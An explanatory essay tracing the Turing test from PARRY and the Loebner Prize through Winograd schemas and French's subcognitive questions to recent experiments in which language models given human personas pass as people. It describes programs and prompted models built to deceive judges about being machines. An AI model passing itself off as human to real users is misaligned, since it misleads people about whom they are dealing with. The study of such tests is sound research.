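*Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) reported a more damaging follow-up experiment, using a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random. Colby and Hilf sent its transcripts to another 200 psychiatrists, and 34 of the 69 who replied (49%) identified the machine correctly. If a test cannot detect a program that answers at random, fooling it is not evidence that a better program is any good, and Colby and Hilf concluded that their test was "weak and nonchallenging". PARRY did not pass by the definition used for modern experiments.

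Psychiatrists did see a difference when Colby asked them for ratings instead of a verdict. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 9 for thought disorder, real patients averaged 2.99, PARRY 3.78 and the random version 5.94. Colby conceded in the paper that, over a teletype, "almost anything is accepted as being human".

Weizenbaum answered with a parody. He announced a model of infantile autism that did not respond at all, just as he said a patient would not, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. The joke is crude about autism, but its logic is sound. If a program plays a character who ignores questions or talks past them, its failures to answer properly count as accurate imitation.

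### The Loebner Prize

In November 1991, Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, sponsored what its organisers billed as the first real Turing test, at the Computer Museum in Boston. Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, and Weizenbaum was a member. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) is an account of the day by one of its referees.

The committee knew that no program could pass Turing's game, so it made the game easier. Each program and each hidden human had a single topic. Judges had to keep to that topic and talk naturally, as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited judges and human players through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computing. Each of the ten judges ranked the players from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for computers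 and those they took for people.

Equipment failures reduced the contest's human players from four to two, against six programs, and the organisers cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program. But five of the ten judges classified the top program, written by Joseph Weintraub, as human, and it won $1,500. Three judges mistook one of the human players, a woman who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

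Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber thought this choice was the key to his success, because whimsy is really a style of conversation rather than a topic, and it excuses any reply. The program worked much like ELIZA. When a judge accused it of trying to make things difficult and added "aren't you?", it rephrased the accusation as a question about why the judge thought so, ending with "aren't i?". This would have been an obvious error in a conversation about burgundy wines, but here it could pass for whimsy. Shieber called the strategy "PARRY's finesse" and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

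The rules also made the program harder to detect. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also excluded. The referees had trouble applying the rules. They agreed that asking whether Washington had any zoos was natural and that asking whether it was bigger than a breadbasket was a trick, but many questions fell somewhere between.

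These restrictions defeated the purpose of testing by conversation, since handling one subject under polite questioning does not show that a program could handle others. Shieber also objected to the prize as an incentive. He compared it with the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded by a British industrialist in 1959 and won in 1977. That prize worked because the basic science already existed and the goal was just out of reach. He imagined an annual version of it in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone with springs on his shoes would win the first year, and everyone else would build bigger springs, because nobody can invent the airfoil in twelve months. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the topic "men vs. women".

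The organisers later removed the topic limit, but entrants kept using tricks. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), mention a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. *Human-Computer Conversation*, an article from the late 1990s, describes a 1998 winner whose persona was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, was programmed to express strong opinions on Bill Clinton and on a lesbian couple he had welcomed to the White House the night before.

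In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize", calling it an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Publicity was a large part of the contest, and Weintraub had advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf. The contest ran until 2019, and no program won the larger prizes Loebner had reserved for passing a full test.

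### Eugene Goostman

At a contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, the University of Reading declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Three programmers had begun work on it in 2001. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, Ukraine, who spoke English as a second language, which gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in his knowledge, clumsy grammar and changes of subject.

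Critics rejected the pass mainly because the organisers' 30% threshold came from Turing's forecast, not his criterion. Even under the organisers' rule, Goostman passed by only one judge. Ten of the 30 judges thought it was human, and nine would not have been enough because the rule required more than 30%. With so few judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19% to 51%, so the result could not show whether the program would usually beat the threshold.

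Goostman's result was not new, either. Weintraub's program had fooled half its judges in 1991, though with gentler rules and a different scoring method, and Dennett had refused to let him call it a pass. Goostman was helped by a well-chosen character, five-minute conversations and judges who mostly accepted the character, but 20 of the 30 still identified it as a machine.

### Hayes and Ford's case against the test

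The contests led some researchers to blame the test itself. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford called it a burden on AI and wanted to move it "from the textbooks to the history books".

Their main objection is to the experimental design. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, because that result may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. If a judge cannot tell a machine from a person, either the machine is very good or the judge asked poor questions. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know which questions reveal intelligence, and the test was supposed to spare us from having to work that out.

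Judges' expectations also change. ELIZA seemed quite human to people when it first appeared, but by the 1990s judges immediately recognized any program that resembled it as a machine. Hayes and Ford added that the game cannot guide research because it does not measure partial success, and that it rewards the wrong skills. They wrote that it would produce "an artificial con artist", because a machine has to hide any ability that people lack and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine.

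Finally, they thought imitation was a poor goal. Early inventors copied birds, sometimes down to the feathers. Engineers made progress when they stopped imitating birds and worked on lift, stability and control separately. People consider aircraft a success even though none could pass for a bird. The Turing test made useful programs that did one job well look like failures because they could not chat.

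Gonçalves replies that this is a case against the contests, not Turing. By his account, Turing had asked whether a machine could learn to converse well enough to pass, whereas Weizenbaum asked how little machinery it takes to fool people, first in a 1962 article called "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent" and then with ELIZA. The Loebner Prize followed Weizenbaum's approach, and Weintraub's *PC Therapist* won its first three rounds. Hayes and Ford wrote when the prize was at its height, and Gonçalves thinks they read its assumptions back into Turing's 1950 thought experiment. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* supports part of this, noting that Turing was careful to call it a "game" and that commentators made it a "test".

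Gonçalves is right about where the contests got their methods. Hayes and Ford also misreport Turing's paper. They say he suggested conversations of about ten minutes and a machine that succeeds 70% of the time, but he wrote of five minutes and of interrogators who are right no more than 70% of the time. Still, the objection about finding no difference applies to anyone who runs the game, whatever Turing intended, and the random version of PARRY is a clear example of the problem. A control such as ELIZA reduces the problem. The complaint about partial success is weaker, because Turing's criterion compares how often judges go wrong, and that frequency can rise gradually.

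### What the contests could measure

Dennett expected to learn little about AI from the Loebner Prize for a long time, but he thought it might teach something about social psychology. The contest did provide some evidence of this kind. Judges who could not probe a program often gave it the benefit of the doubt, they accepted odd replies from an odd character, and some mistook a knowledgeable person for a machine. Shieber doubted that the contest could support firm conclusions even about social psychology, because nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. For example, there were two fewer human players than planned, so a judge who followed the instructions could not call a human a computer without also calling a computer a human.

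The contests were an even poorer guide to the state of AI. Almost all the entrants were amateurs, and researchers in language processing had stayed away because work on winning the prize would not have advanced their field. The contests therefore could not show what the best methods of the time could do, although Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 event, took the programs' resemblance to ELIZA as a sign that the field had made little progress in 25 years. The contests also could not show that a program understood anything, since judges were forbidden to press it in the ways that might have exposed a lack of understanding.

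Colby's ratings were better suited to tracking progress. In 1974 he reported that an improved PARRY scored 5.48 out of 9 for understanding what the interviewer said, up from 5.25 for an earlier version. Real patients scored 7.42.

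## Why the test was thought out of reach, and how language models reached it

The contest programs did well by steering judges away from hard questions. Many researchers thought no machine would ever handle those questions, because the answers depend on things people learn by living in the world, and nobody could write all of that down. Jones and Bergen found that language models, which learned most of what they know from text, have since passed a three-party test.

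### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think its main aim was unrealistic. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

In the sentence "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator may need a different word for each. Readers who know the box is a toy box choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program would enable a computer to do the same.

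Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation, thought that an ambiguous word becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true only for intelligent readers. A program might treat "inkstand" as a clue that "pen" means a writing tool. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because the same clue appears there even though "pen" means an enclosure.

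Colleagues also suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel said that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

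Bar-Hillel accepted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific texts, but argued that as long as they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the output. He also warned that partial success did not mean the goal was near, since the last 20% of the ambiguities would take many times the effort of the first 80%. He attached the argument to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which includes a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics".

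### The councilmen and the demonstrators

In 1972 Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at MIT, published a similar example about a pronoun. In the version researchers now use, the sentence is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about councils, protests and permits to tell who "they" are. In Winograd's original the demonstrators were women, so a French translator would have to choose between "ils" and "elles".

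In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, turned this pattern into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He proposed it as an alternative to the Turing test, which he thought rewarded evasion. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, but that difference changes what a pronoun refers to. Another example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

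Levesque and his colleagues set conditions to rule out shortcuts. The answer must be obvious to people but impossible to find from simple word associations. They rejected "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" because pills are never pregnant, and a program could get the answer from that alone. The test has no judge to win over, and a program can't change the subject. Anyone can score the result, and random guessing gets 50%.

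The organisers held a competition in 2016 and offered $25,000 for a program that answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. The best entry scored 58%. Guessing would have scored about 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers.

### Rules for using rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more general argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI programs of the time stored facts and followed explicit rules. Dreyfus held that everyday understanding is mainly know-how, such as knowing how far to stand from someone while talking, and that know-how does not consist of stored facts. He also argued that a rule applies only in the right circumstances, so a program needs a further rule to recognise those circumstances, another to know when that one applies, and so on without end. People avoid this regress, in his view, because they are already in a situation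 and see what matters in it.

In the 1979 edition, Dreyfus discussed what it would take for a program to understand chairs. A chair is for sitting, but that depends on human bodies, which get tired and have knees that bend a certain way, and on tables, customs and occasions. He thought a programmer who tried to write all this down would never finish.

Dreyfus still approved of Turing's test as a goal for AI. He thought it asked a machine to compete only in the "disembodied areas of human behavior", so a machine could win without being able to cross a busy street. Robert French disagreed that the test was limited to those areas.

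### Questions for someone with a body

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he argued that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as people do, and he devised questions to expose machines that had not. He called these questions *subcognitive* because the answers come from associations people make unconsciously.

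Before the game, the interrogator puts her questions to a sample of people from the human witness's culture. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and decides that the human is the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

Some of the interrogator's questions test reaction time. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and French thought a machine could not know the strength of all such links in advance. Other questions require a rating from 0 to 10, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as a name for a breakfast cereal, or for air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. Another is how plausible "Flugly" is as a name for a child's teddy bear, or for a glamorous film star. French argued that "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", which suit a bear, and that the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling. No dictionary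 lists the word, and an interrogator can invent any number of others. Ordinary words work too, as in "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" or "Rate purses as weapons".

French argued that such questions cannot be banned as unfair, because nobody can separate them from fair ones. Judging a joke, an advertising slogan or a line of poetry draws on the same associations, and the interrogator in Turing's paper asked about a line in a sonnet.

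French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, extended the method to bodily experience. His interrogator asks for ratings of smells, such as a wet bath towel or a hospital corridor. She asks whether holding Coca-Cola in the mouth feels more like cold water on the head, a slap, cold soup, or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone French had asked chose the foot. She also tells the witnesses to press their palms together, fold down the middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to separate each of the other pairs of fingertips. A person who tries this finds that the ring fingers won't part. French concluded that a machine's chances of passing were "virtually non-existent".

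French considered this a flaw in the test rather than in machines. He imagined philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls, who certify that something flies only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes and bats would both fail. He thought the Turing test similarly detects human intelligence and would fail an intelligent being that had lived differently.

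### A first answer from word statistics

Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, agreed that the test was too narrow but thought French was wrong about what a machine without a body could do. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to answer French's own examples. His program, PMI-IR, measured how often one phrase appears near another:

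score = (pages with both phrases close together) ÷ (pages with the phrase under test)

For "coconut shells as musical instruments" the result was 5 ÷ 1,880, or 0.0027. Radios scored 0.0012 and banana peels 0.00033. Turney converted these numbers to French's scale, which gave coconut shells 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1. An informal survey suggested that people would rank them the same way. For "Flugly" he searched for words beginning with "Flu" and got 10 for the teddy bear, 2 for the accountant and 1 for the film star, the order French expected.

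The evidence was thin. Turney translated each question into a search himself, though he allowed himself only one try. The score for the film star came from a single page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near "Fluid".

In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) then tried PMI-IR on new questions. They asked 26 undergraduates to rate how well various words described lawyers. The students placed slimeballs, sharks and dogs near the top, but the program gave slimeballs 1.06 out of 10, slightly less than kangaroos. When it rated first names for a father and then for a mother, the ratings correlated at 0.99, and "John" came first for both. Texts that mention fathers usually mention mothers nearby, and the program used only information about which words appeared near each other. French and Labiouse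 added that a clever interrogator could discard every question the program answered well and keep the rest.

Turney thought that much of human experience leaves a recoverable trace in text, but French and Labiouse doubted that statistics about neighbouring words would ever be enough.

### Forecasts and a bet

Turing's forecasts were more hopeful than French's, though not as hopeful as people often suppose. He expected his five-minute result by about 2000, but as Gonçalves notes, it took more than seventy years instead of fifty. In 1952 he estimated that a machine would need at least a hundred years to succeed in a game with no questions barred, which means 2052 or later. Judges in recent experiments could ask what they liked, but only for a few minutes, so whether that forecast has failed depends on how long and how expert he meant the questioning to be.

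In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, made a $20,000 bet with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, and that learning from books builds on it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil reasoned that scientists would work out how the brain functions and build programs that think in the same way.

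KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per witness, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. All the witnesses may invent life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- at least two of the three judges call it human;
- when each judge ranks the four witnesses from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

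The ranking is stricter than it looks. A computer exactly as convincing as the people would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so it would be in the top two only half the time, or somewhat more because ties count in its favour. A session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't say how many the computer must win. A committee with one member for each side and a third in between decides such details.

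Kurzweil did not accept Eugene Goostman's result in 2014, and he expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet is still open in 2026. Language models have passed in conversations of five or 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, but the bet requires two hours. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 forecasters gave a computer an 85% chance of meeting the bet's terms in time.

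### From guessing letters to holding a conversation

The method that succeeded grew out of a guessing game rather than the copying of the brain that Kurzweil had expected, and nobody wrote Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia. In 1951 Claude Shannon published an experiment in which a person guessed a text one character at a time, including spaces, until each was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the person guessed 79 correctly on the first try and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

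Shannon measured predictability in *bits*. If a predictor gave the correct letter a probability p, that letter counts as log₂(1/p) bits. A predictor with no information about English gives each of the 27 characters the same probability, which works out to about 4.75 bits per character. From his results, Shannon estimated that English averages between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for a reader who can see the previous hundred letters. At one bit per letter, the reader predicts as well on average as someone who always gives the correct letter a 50% chance.

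People guess this well because they use everything they know. Spelling helps them guess the end of a word, and grammar helps them guess what kind of word comes next. Knowledge of the world helps too. For example, a reader who knows about toy boxes can guess where John will find one.

Next-word predictions also give the probability of a whole text, by the *chain rule*:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

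The vertical bar means "given". The probability of a reply, given the conversation so far, is likewise the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the conversation and the earlier words of the reply. A program that can predict the next word can therefore produce replies by picking a word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again.

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this to connect prediction with Turing's game. Suppose a machine has exactly the same probabilities over replies as people do, whatever the judge has said. Its transcripts then have the same probabilities as human ones, and the judge has only the transcripts to go on. If P(t) is the probability of a transcript t with a human witness, Q(t) is the probability with the machine, and the judge is equally likely to meet either, the best possible judge is right with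 probability

½ + ¼ × (the sum of |P(t) − Q(t)| over all transcripts).

If P and Q are the same, the sum is zero and no judge can do better than chance. This is true however the machine gets its probabilities, so the result by itself implies nothing about understanding. A machine that looked up stored replies with the right frequencies would do equally well.

No real model matches people exactly, and small errors add up. If a person's words are on average 10% more probable under the human distribution than under the model's, then after 100 words the evidence favours "human" by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 to one, and an ideal judge would be almost certain. An imperfect model can pass because real judges can't do this calculation.

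### How a language model learns to talk

Developers of a language model start with a *neural network*, a very large formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. They divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A training program then calculates a loss from the probability given to the token that actually came next, using the same measure as Shannon. The loss is 6.6 bits if that probability was 1% and one bit if it was 50%. The program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and it repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

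Most models since 2017 use a design called the *transformer*, which lets the network use every earlier token within a fixed limit, now many thousands of words, so a name on the first page can affect a prediction on the tenth. By contrast, PMI-IR counted how often two phrases appeared within ten words of each other.

Turing's estimate of 10⁹ binary digits of storage was much too low. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 2,800 times his figure when stored at 16 binary digits each. Turing did suspect that a machine might improve suddenly once it was large enough, and he wondered whether it might have something like the critical size of an atomic pile. Gonçalves sees this effect in how markedly models improve once their data and computing power pass certain levels, though he adds that people tend to over-interpret it.

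After this first stage, the model can continue documents but does not reliably converse. If a user types a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on conversations in which people wrote good replies. They then have people compare replies, fit a second model to those preferences, and adjust the first to produce replies that the second scores highly. OpenAI described this method in 2022 and used it for ChatGPT. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Turing proposed that his child machine learn from rewards and punishments in a similar way.

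The later training moves the model away from the distribution of human text that Mahoney's argument requires. It makes the model polite, knowledgeable and tidy, which can reveal that it is a machine in a Turing test. A persona prompt counteracts this because the model then predicts what would follow a description of a particular kind of person.

### The councilmen as a prediction problem

Winograd's sentence shows how a language model can acquire knowledge of the world through prediction alone. In 2018 two Google researchers, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, replaced the pronoun in such sentences with each noun it could refer to and checked which version a language model gave a higher probability. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method, and are for the words that follow "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because the …".

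| Next word | Its probability | Then "feared violence" | Then "advocated violence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| councilmen | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| demonstrators | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

By the chain rule, the "feared" sentence has a probability of 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 with the councilmen and 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0004 with the demonstrators. The councilmen are 15 times as likely, so the model gives a probability of about 94% that "they" means the councilmen. With "advocated", the products are 0.00003 for the councilmen and 0.0008 for the demonstrators, so the probability that "they" means the demonstrators is about 96%.

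The model's training text includes many reports of officials who refused permits and the reasons they gave. Training adjusted the model's parameters until such reasons became more probable after "councilmen" than after "demonstrators", though no line in this calculation records that councils worry about disorder.

Trinh and Le's models got about 64% of 273 Winograd problems right. By 2019 other researchers had passed 90% with a larger model that they had trained further on similar problems. By then Winograd's own sentence had appeared in many papers and web pages, so a correct answer to it proves little, and the original collection was small. Another group therefore wrote a new set of about 44,000 problems, WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those that could be solved through word associations. People scored 94% on it and the best model of 2019 scored 79%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for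 GPT-4 in 2023.

### What became of the arguments

Language models have refuted Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen". He was right that the surrounding words are not enough and that the reader needs to know the sizes of things, but wrong that someone would have to supply this knowledge as an encyclopedia. Writers seldom state that playpens are bigger than toy boxes, but they describe children and toys inside playpens and pens inside pockets, and a model that predicts such texts well has to reflect the difference in size. Weaver's idea of reading enough words on either side works once the model has learned from billions of other words. Language models solved Winograd's example in the same way.

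Dreyfus's argument was about explicit rules, and developers of language models avoided it by not writing any. In that respect their success supports him, since the programs he criticised never became able to converse. But he and his brother Stuart wrote in 1988 that even a neural network might require human needs, emotions and a human-like body to generalise as people do. That now looks wrong for conversation, though passing the test does not refute his point about bodily skill, because the test involves only typing.

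French's rating questions are now much less effective at telling machines from people. A language model uses the whole question, so it is unlikely to rate "John" a good name for a mother. The best evidence about harder cases comes from psychologists' *norms*, which are average human ratings of words. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* compared four models with people on 21 features of 695 words that children learn early. The models' ratings were close to people's on several features, including how concrete a word is and how easily a human body can interact with the thing it names.

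*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that models' ratings of how words relate to the senses matched people's much less closely than their ratings of features such as familiarity. Models trained on images as well as text did no better on sight than those trained on text alone. The quality of the model mattered a great deal. People rated "lemon" 4.45 for taste, while the small Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01 and GPT-4o rated it 4.49.

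Some of the remaining errors are the kind French would have predicted. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), a model rated "saline" high for taste, presumably because saline is salty. People rated it low because they know it from hospitals. They rated "wheat" higher for taste than the model did, probably because they were thinking of bread. Training can narrow such gaps. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings.

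*Words that make SENSE* (2026) comes closest to a "Flugly" test. It derived sensory ratings for invented words from a model's internal representations of words and compared these with people's choices. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight, 0.54 for taste, 0.18 for smell and 0.16 for touch, and the last two were not distinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that an invented word's sound and spelling carry over into text better than smell or touch does, though a derived rating may understate what a model would answer if asked directly.

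To pass under French's method, a model only has to come as close to the average as the human witness does, and individuals differ from the average too. A model that has learned from millions of writers might be closer to the average than any one person. An interrogator could look for answers that are too typical, but that would be a different test from the one French proposed in 1990.

French's questions about the body are the strongest remaining part of his argument. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (2012), he conceded that a machine with enough recorded human experience might answer even these, since someone has probably tried the finger experiment and posted the result. He had already published the answer in his own papers. Yet in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, also from 2012, he was still "convinced no machine will pass" in the foreseeable future, because an interrogator could always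 find another quirk of the body. A person can answer a new question about fingers in seconds by trying it, but a model has to work out the answer from what people have written about hands.

French's prediction was about an interrogator who arrives with a survey of human answers and a list of questions the model has already failed. The judges whom language models have fooled had neither, so those results don't refute it. They do refute the broader expectation that a machine without a human life would soon be recognized as one in open conversation with ordinary people.

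## Controlled tests of language models against humans

Most judges in experiments on language models have been students and online participants who made up their questions as they went along, unlike the interrogator French imagined, who would prepare a list in advance. Between 2023 and 2026, judges became much worse at identifying the machine, partly because the models improved and partly because researchers learned how to instruct them.

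### A two-minute game with 1.5 million players

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that AI21 Labs ran in 2023. In its first month, over 1.5 million people had more than 10 million conversations. A player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages could have at most 100 characters, and players had 20 seconds to write each one, so each side usually sent four or five.

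The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4, and each had a character. One was "Maria", a sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths, misspelt words and refused to answer factual questions. The developers also gave bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave if the other player was offensive.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games, 73% of games with a person and 60% of games with a bot. Jannai and colleagues described the 60% as not much higher than chance, but that makes the bots look better than they were, because players called a person human 73% of the time and a bot human only 40% of the time. The three percentages imply that roughly two games in five were against a bot, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time, not far below the overall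 68%.

Many players relied on spelling, because they thought only people made typos. In 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7% of the time. The rate was about 60% when players asked about religion, opinions or relationships. Players did better, at 68%, in 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts, possibly because the developers had not given the bots enough recent information.

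The large number of games makes sampling error negligible, but the game was not a controlled experiment. It had no weak program for comparison, and the published rates combine many different bots. Many human players also pretended to be bots for fun, which made real people harder to recognise.

### GPT-4 alone with a judge

Jones and Bergen ran a more careful two-party test in 2024, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned one group to be human witnesses. Each person in the other four groups spent five minutes questioning a single witness, either GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Jones and Bergen instructed the language models to play a terse young person who used slang and did not take the game very seriously.

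Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. In a two-party test, GPT-4's 54% should be compared with the 67% for real people, so being close to 50% does not make it a pass. With about 100 games per witness, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that judges could tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than by guessing, but does not quite establish it.

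### The three-party tests that GPT-4 failed

Three-party tests of the same generation of models had very different results. In one, Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games with GPT-4, and the judges correctly identified it in nine. Random guessing would get at least nine of ten right only about 1.1% of the time. The judges said they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the person did.

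Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, argued that the conclusion that GPT-4 fails the test rested on rigid criteria and limited data. He also rejected Restrepo Echavarría's claim that nobody had previously run a minimally serious test, and defended the two-party form as valid. His criticism of the data is only partly right. Nine correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so ten games are too few to estimate closely how easily people spot GPT-4. But they are enough to show that these judges did better than chance.

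*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's 1950 rules more closely than anyone had before. The researchers recruited people at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and excluded the computer science and philosophy departments from the machine games, because Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts about machines. They analysed 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 games in which a man imitated a woman. Judges correctly identified the machine in 36 games (97%) and the man in 16 (43%). To pass by Turing's criterion, the machine had to fool judges at least as often as the man did, so it clearly failed.

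The machine games lasted 14 minutes on average and the man-woman games 24 minutes, but judges who took longer were not significantly more accurate, so time does not obviously explain why Temtsin and colleagues got such a different result from the five-minute tests. The prompt may explain more. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to play a student at the university, answer in formal language in no more than two sentences, and make frequent grammatical errors. This odd combination was nearly the opposite of the slang that had worked in the two-party test. They also instructed the model to pause before answering, which it can't do by writing text, so its speed may have revealed that it was a machine unless the software added a delay.

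Temtsin and colleagues concluded that claims that language models had passed the test were unsupported. That was fair for GPT-4-Turbo with the one prompt they tested, but their result can't show how the model would perform with a better one.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested models with and without a persona prompt in the same experiment. They released the main results as a preprint in March 2025, and *PNAS* published the full paper in May 2026.

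Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with GPT-4o and ELIZA for comparison. The basic prompt told a model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. It also contained the rules of the game, a description of the interface, recent news and details that the human players would know, such as the students' current courses. The persona prompt added instructions to respond as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study.

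The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and, in a second study that repeated the first, 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. The judge saw a split screen with two chats, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes before choosing the human and giving a reason. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the machine's messages according to their length. Over his or her four rounds, each judge met one machine from each of these groups:

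- ELIZA or GPT-4o with the basic prompt;
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa with the basic prompt;
- LLaMa with the persona prompt;
- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt.

Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had eight messages, so judges usually decided after about four replies from each witness. The table gives the machine's wins, the games in which the judge took it for the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
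|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. LLaMa won 56% with it and 38% without it. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o won 21%, no better than the 23% won by ELIZA, a script from the 1960s.

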